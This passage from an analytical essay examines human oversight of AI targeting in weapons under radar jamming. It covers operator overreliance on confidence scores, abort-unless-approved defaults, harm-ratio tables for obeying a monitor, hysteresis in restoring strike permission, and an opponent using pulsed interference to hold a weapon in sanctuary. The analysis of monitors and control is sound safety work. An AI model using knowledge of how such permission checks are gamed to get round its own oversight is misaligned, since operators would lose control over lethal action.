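The check also fails when the network performs better than a person. An operator shown a heavily jammed radar profile that *JointHRRP-Net* could still identify would probably recognise nothing. The operator could then approve the network's answer on trust, which adds no safety, or reject it, which gives up the ability that justified using the network.

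An operator is more likely to trust a confident wrong output than to doubt it. In *Military AI*, Oktenli describes an operator with seconds to act on a recommendation shown with 87% confidence, and argues that people often defer to such a number. Bosch's radar network was about as confident in its wrong answers, so an operator relying on the display would have had little reason to doubt them. It would be more useful to display the measured interference, or how often the network is right at that level of interference, than the network's own confidence score.

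Operators may also have little time to decide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, describes how people turn from decision-makers into supervisors as systems become more autonomous, while the pace of operations leaves them less time to think. Its second part defines meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the output, not just to be present. People can exercise this ability at the moment of decision or earlier, through authority over the design. Under jamming, decisions about the design may be the only ones a person can make with good data.

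The weapon's default when the operator does not answer is therefore a critical design choice. The directive's "operator-supervised" weapons let a person step in and stop an attack, so the attack continues if the operator does not respond. If jamming cuts the link, such a weapon has no supervisor. In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that in high-stakes strikes the weapon should instead pause for a fixed time and abort unless a person has approved. Low-risk actions, such as collecting more sensor data, would need no approval. The operator then has four possible outcomes to keep in mind: the weapon acts, hands the decision to a person, holds or aborts.

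Pausing is the safer default near civilians, but a missile with ten seconds of flight left cannot pause for long, and a ship under attack from many missiles may not survive the delay.

### A wrong strike against a missed one

How cautious a weapon should be depends on how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target. Let $h$ be that ratio. If a rule leads to $W$ wrong strikes and $M$ missed targets, its total harm, measured in missed targets, is

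$$hW + M .$$

For the 1,000 answers under heavy jamming, the loss is $800h$ if the weapon ignores the monitor, $40h + 60$ if it follows the monitor, and 200 if it never strikes. With $h = 10$, these losses are 8,000, 460 and 200, so never striking is best. In ordinary conditions, with 20% of the answers wrong, the same monitor lets 10 wrong strikes through and rejects 240 real targets. The losses are then 2,000, 340 and 800, so the weapon should follow the monitor.

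| Harm of a wrong strike, in missed targets | Best rule when 20% of answers are wrong | Best rule when 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ignore the monitor | Ignore the monitor |
| 1 | Ignore the monitor | Obey the monitor |
| 10 | Obey the monitor | Never strike |
| 100 | Never strike | Never strike |

Each of the simple rules is the best choice somewhere in this table, which explains some of the disagreement between people who have different weapons in mind. In the rows with ratios of 1 and 10, the best rule changes as the jamming gets worse, which also supports staged permissions. At a ratio of 10, once most of the network's answers are wrong, a weapon should stop acting on even the answers its monitor accepts. It therefore needs to measure the interference separately, because neither the network's answers nor the monitor's decisions directly reveal the error rate.

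The ratio of the harm from a wrong shot to the harm from a missed target differs greatly between weapons. For an interceptor that defends a crowded base, a missed missile might kill 50 people and a wrong shot might kill the two crew members of a friendly jet. On deaths alone, the ratio is 0.04. For a loitering munition over a town, the missed target might be a truck that the army can attack tomorrow, while a wrong strike might kill a busload of civilians, and the ratio could easily exceed 100.

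However, even when the ratio is low, ignoring the alarms can do more harm than good if the classifier is bad. Where friendly flights vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as in Iraq in 2003, even a low error rate can produce more wrong strikes than stopped missiles. At a ratio of 0.04, ignoring the alarms is harmful on balance if the system makes more than 25 wrong strikes for each additional missile it stops.

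The calculation has other limits. Many wrong answers lead to a strike on a decoy or empty ground, which wastes a munition and perhaps reveals the attacker, but kills nobody. Other wrong strikes do harm beyond the deaths they cause, as when an ally closes its bases in response. The law of war also forbids attacks directed at civilians whatever the military gain, so a commander cannot treat their deaths as just another harm to weigh against missed tanks. Finally, people have to set the ratio before the mission, because a weapon cannot work it out from a jammed sensor.

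### Withdraw at once, restore slowly

After an alarm, a weapon also needs a rule for regaining permission to strike. Oktenli argues that it should lose permission immediately but regain it only after a deliberate check. A clean reading may come from a brief gap in the interference, which the opponent may have arranged.

Suppose a loitering munition checks its sensor every second, and interference comes in pulses, three seconds on and two seconds off, for one minute. If the munition may attack whenever the sensor passes the check, it has permission for 24 of the 60 seconds, in twelve two-second windows. After coasting through a pulse, its tracker may pick up a different vehicle, which the munition is then permitted to attack. The opponent also controls the timing of these windows and could open them when a decoy is in view.

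A munition can be designed to lose permission at the first pulse of interference and regain it only after ten consecutive seconds without interference. Engineers call this gap between the conditions for switching off and on hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler does not switch constantly around a single temperature.

Waiting also reduces the chance that permission returns by mistake. Suppose the sensor stays jammed for a minute, and each one-second check independently has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If a single pass restores permission, the weapon has a 95% chance of regaining it at least once. If it takes five passes in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 60,000.

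But repeated checks by the same sensor and network are rarely independent, and a persistent error passes five checks as easily as one. Oktenli therefore lists other evidence besides persistence that could restore permission, including corroboration from an independent source and new input from an operator. These matter much more against a persistent error than a longer wait does.

Slow recovery also makes the sanctuary easier for the opponent to maintain. With the ten-second rule, one second of interference in every ten keeps the weapon from striking, so the opponent need only transmit for a tenth of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He uses this as a reason against restoring permission after one good reading, but it is also a drawback of making the weapon wait. A useful reduced mode lessens the drawback, and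 a second sensor could shorten the wait, but neither removes the trade-off, so a designer has to set the waiting time according to the harm ratio. Oktenli also wants the recovery rule to vary, with a short-range defence under massed attack following a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

His proposal includes a further safeguard that adds little burden. An operator's approval of a strike should apply only to the evidence it was based on. The approval lapses if, before the strike, the tracker switches to another vehicle or the navigation solution or network version changes. Without this condition, an approval given before the jamming could authorise an attack on whatever the tracker finds afterwards.

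In his other Modern War Institute article, Oktenli argues that the mechanism that grants permission should sit outside the AI system, where nobody can manipulate it through the model's inputs. This protects the rule but not the evidence the rule uses. If the network labels an object "tank" with high confidence and the monitor raises no alarm, the external mechanism will still permit the strike.

Testers could check much of this on a range. They usually record whether interference fools the classifier. Oktenli wants them also to plot the weapon's permissions second by second during the attack, to see whether they shrink when they should, return too early or switch back and forth under pulsed interference. His article gives no results from such a test. The *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* is a platform for experiments with staged authority and enforced recovery, but a rover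 can stop when it loses its permissions, so the testbed avoids the hardest part of the problem for a munition in flight, which cannot stop.
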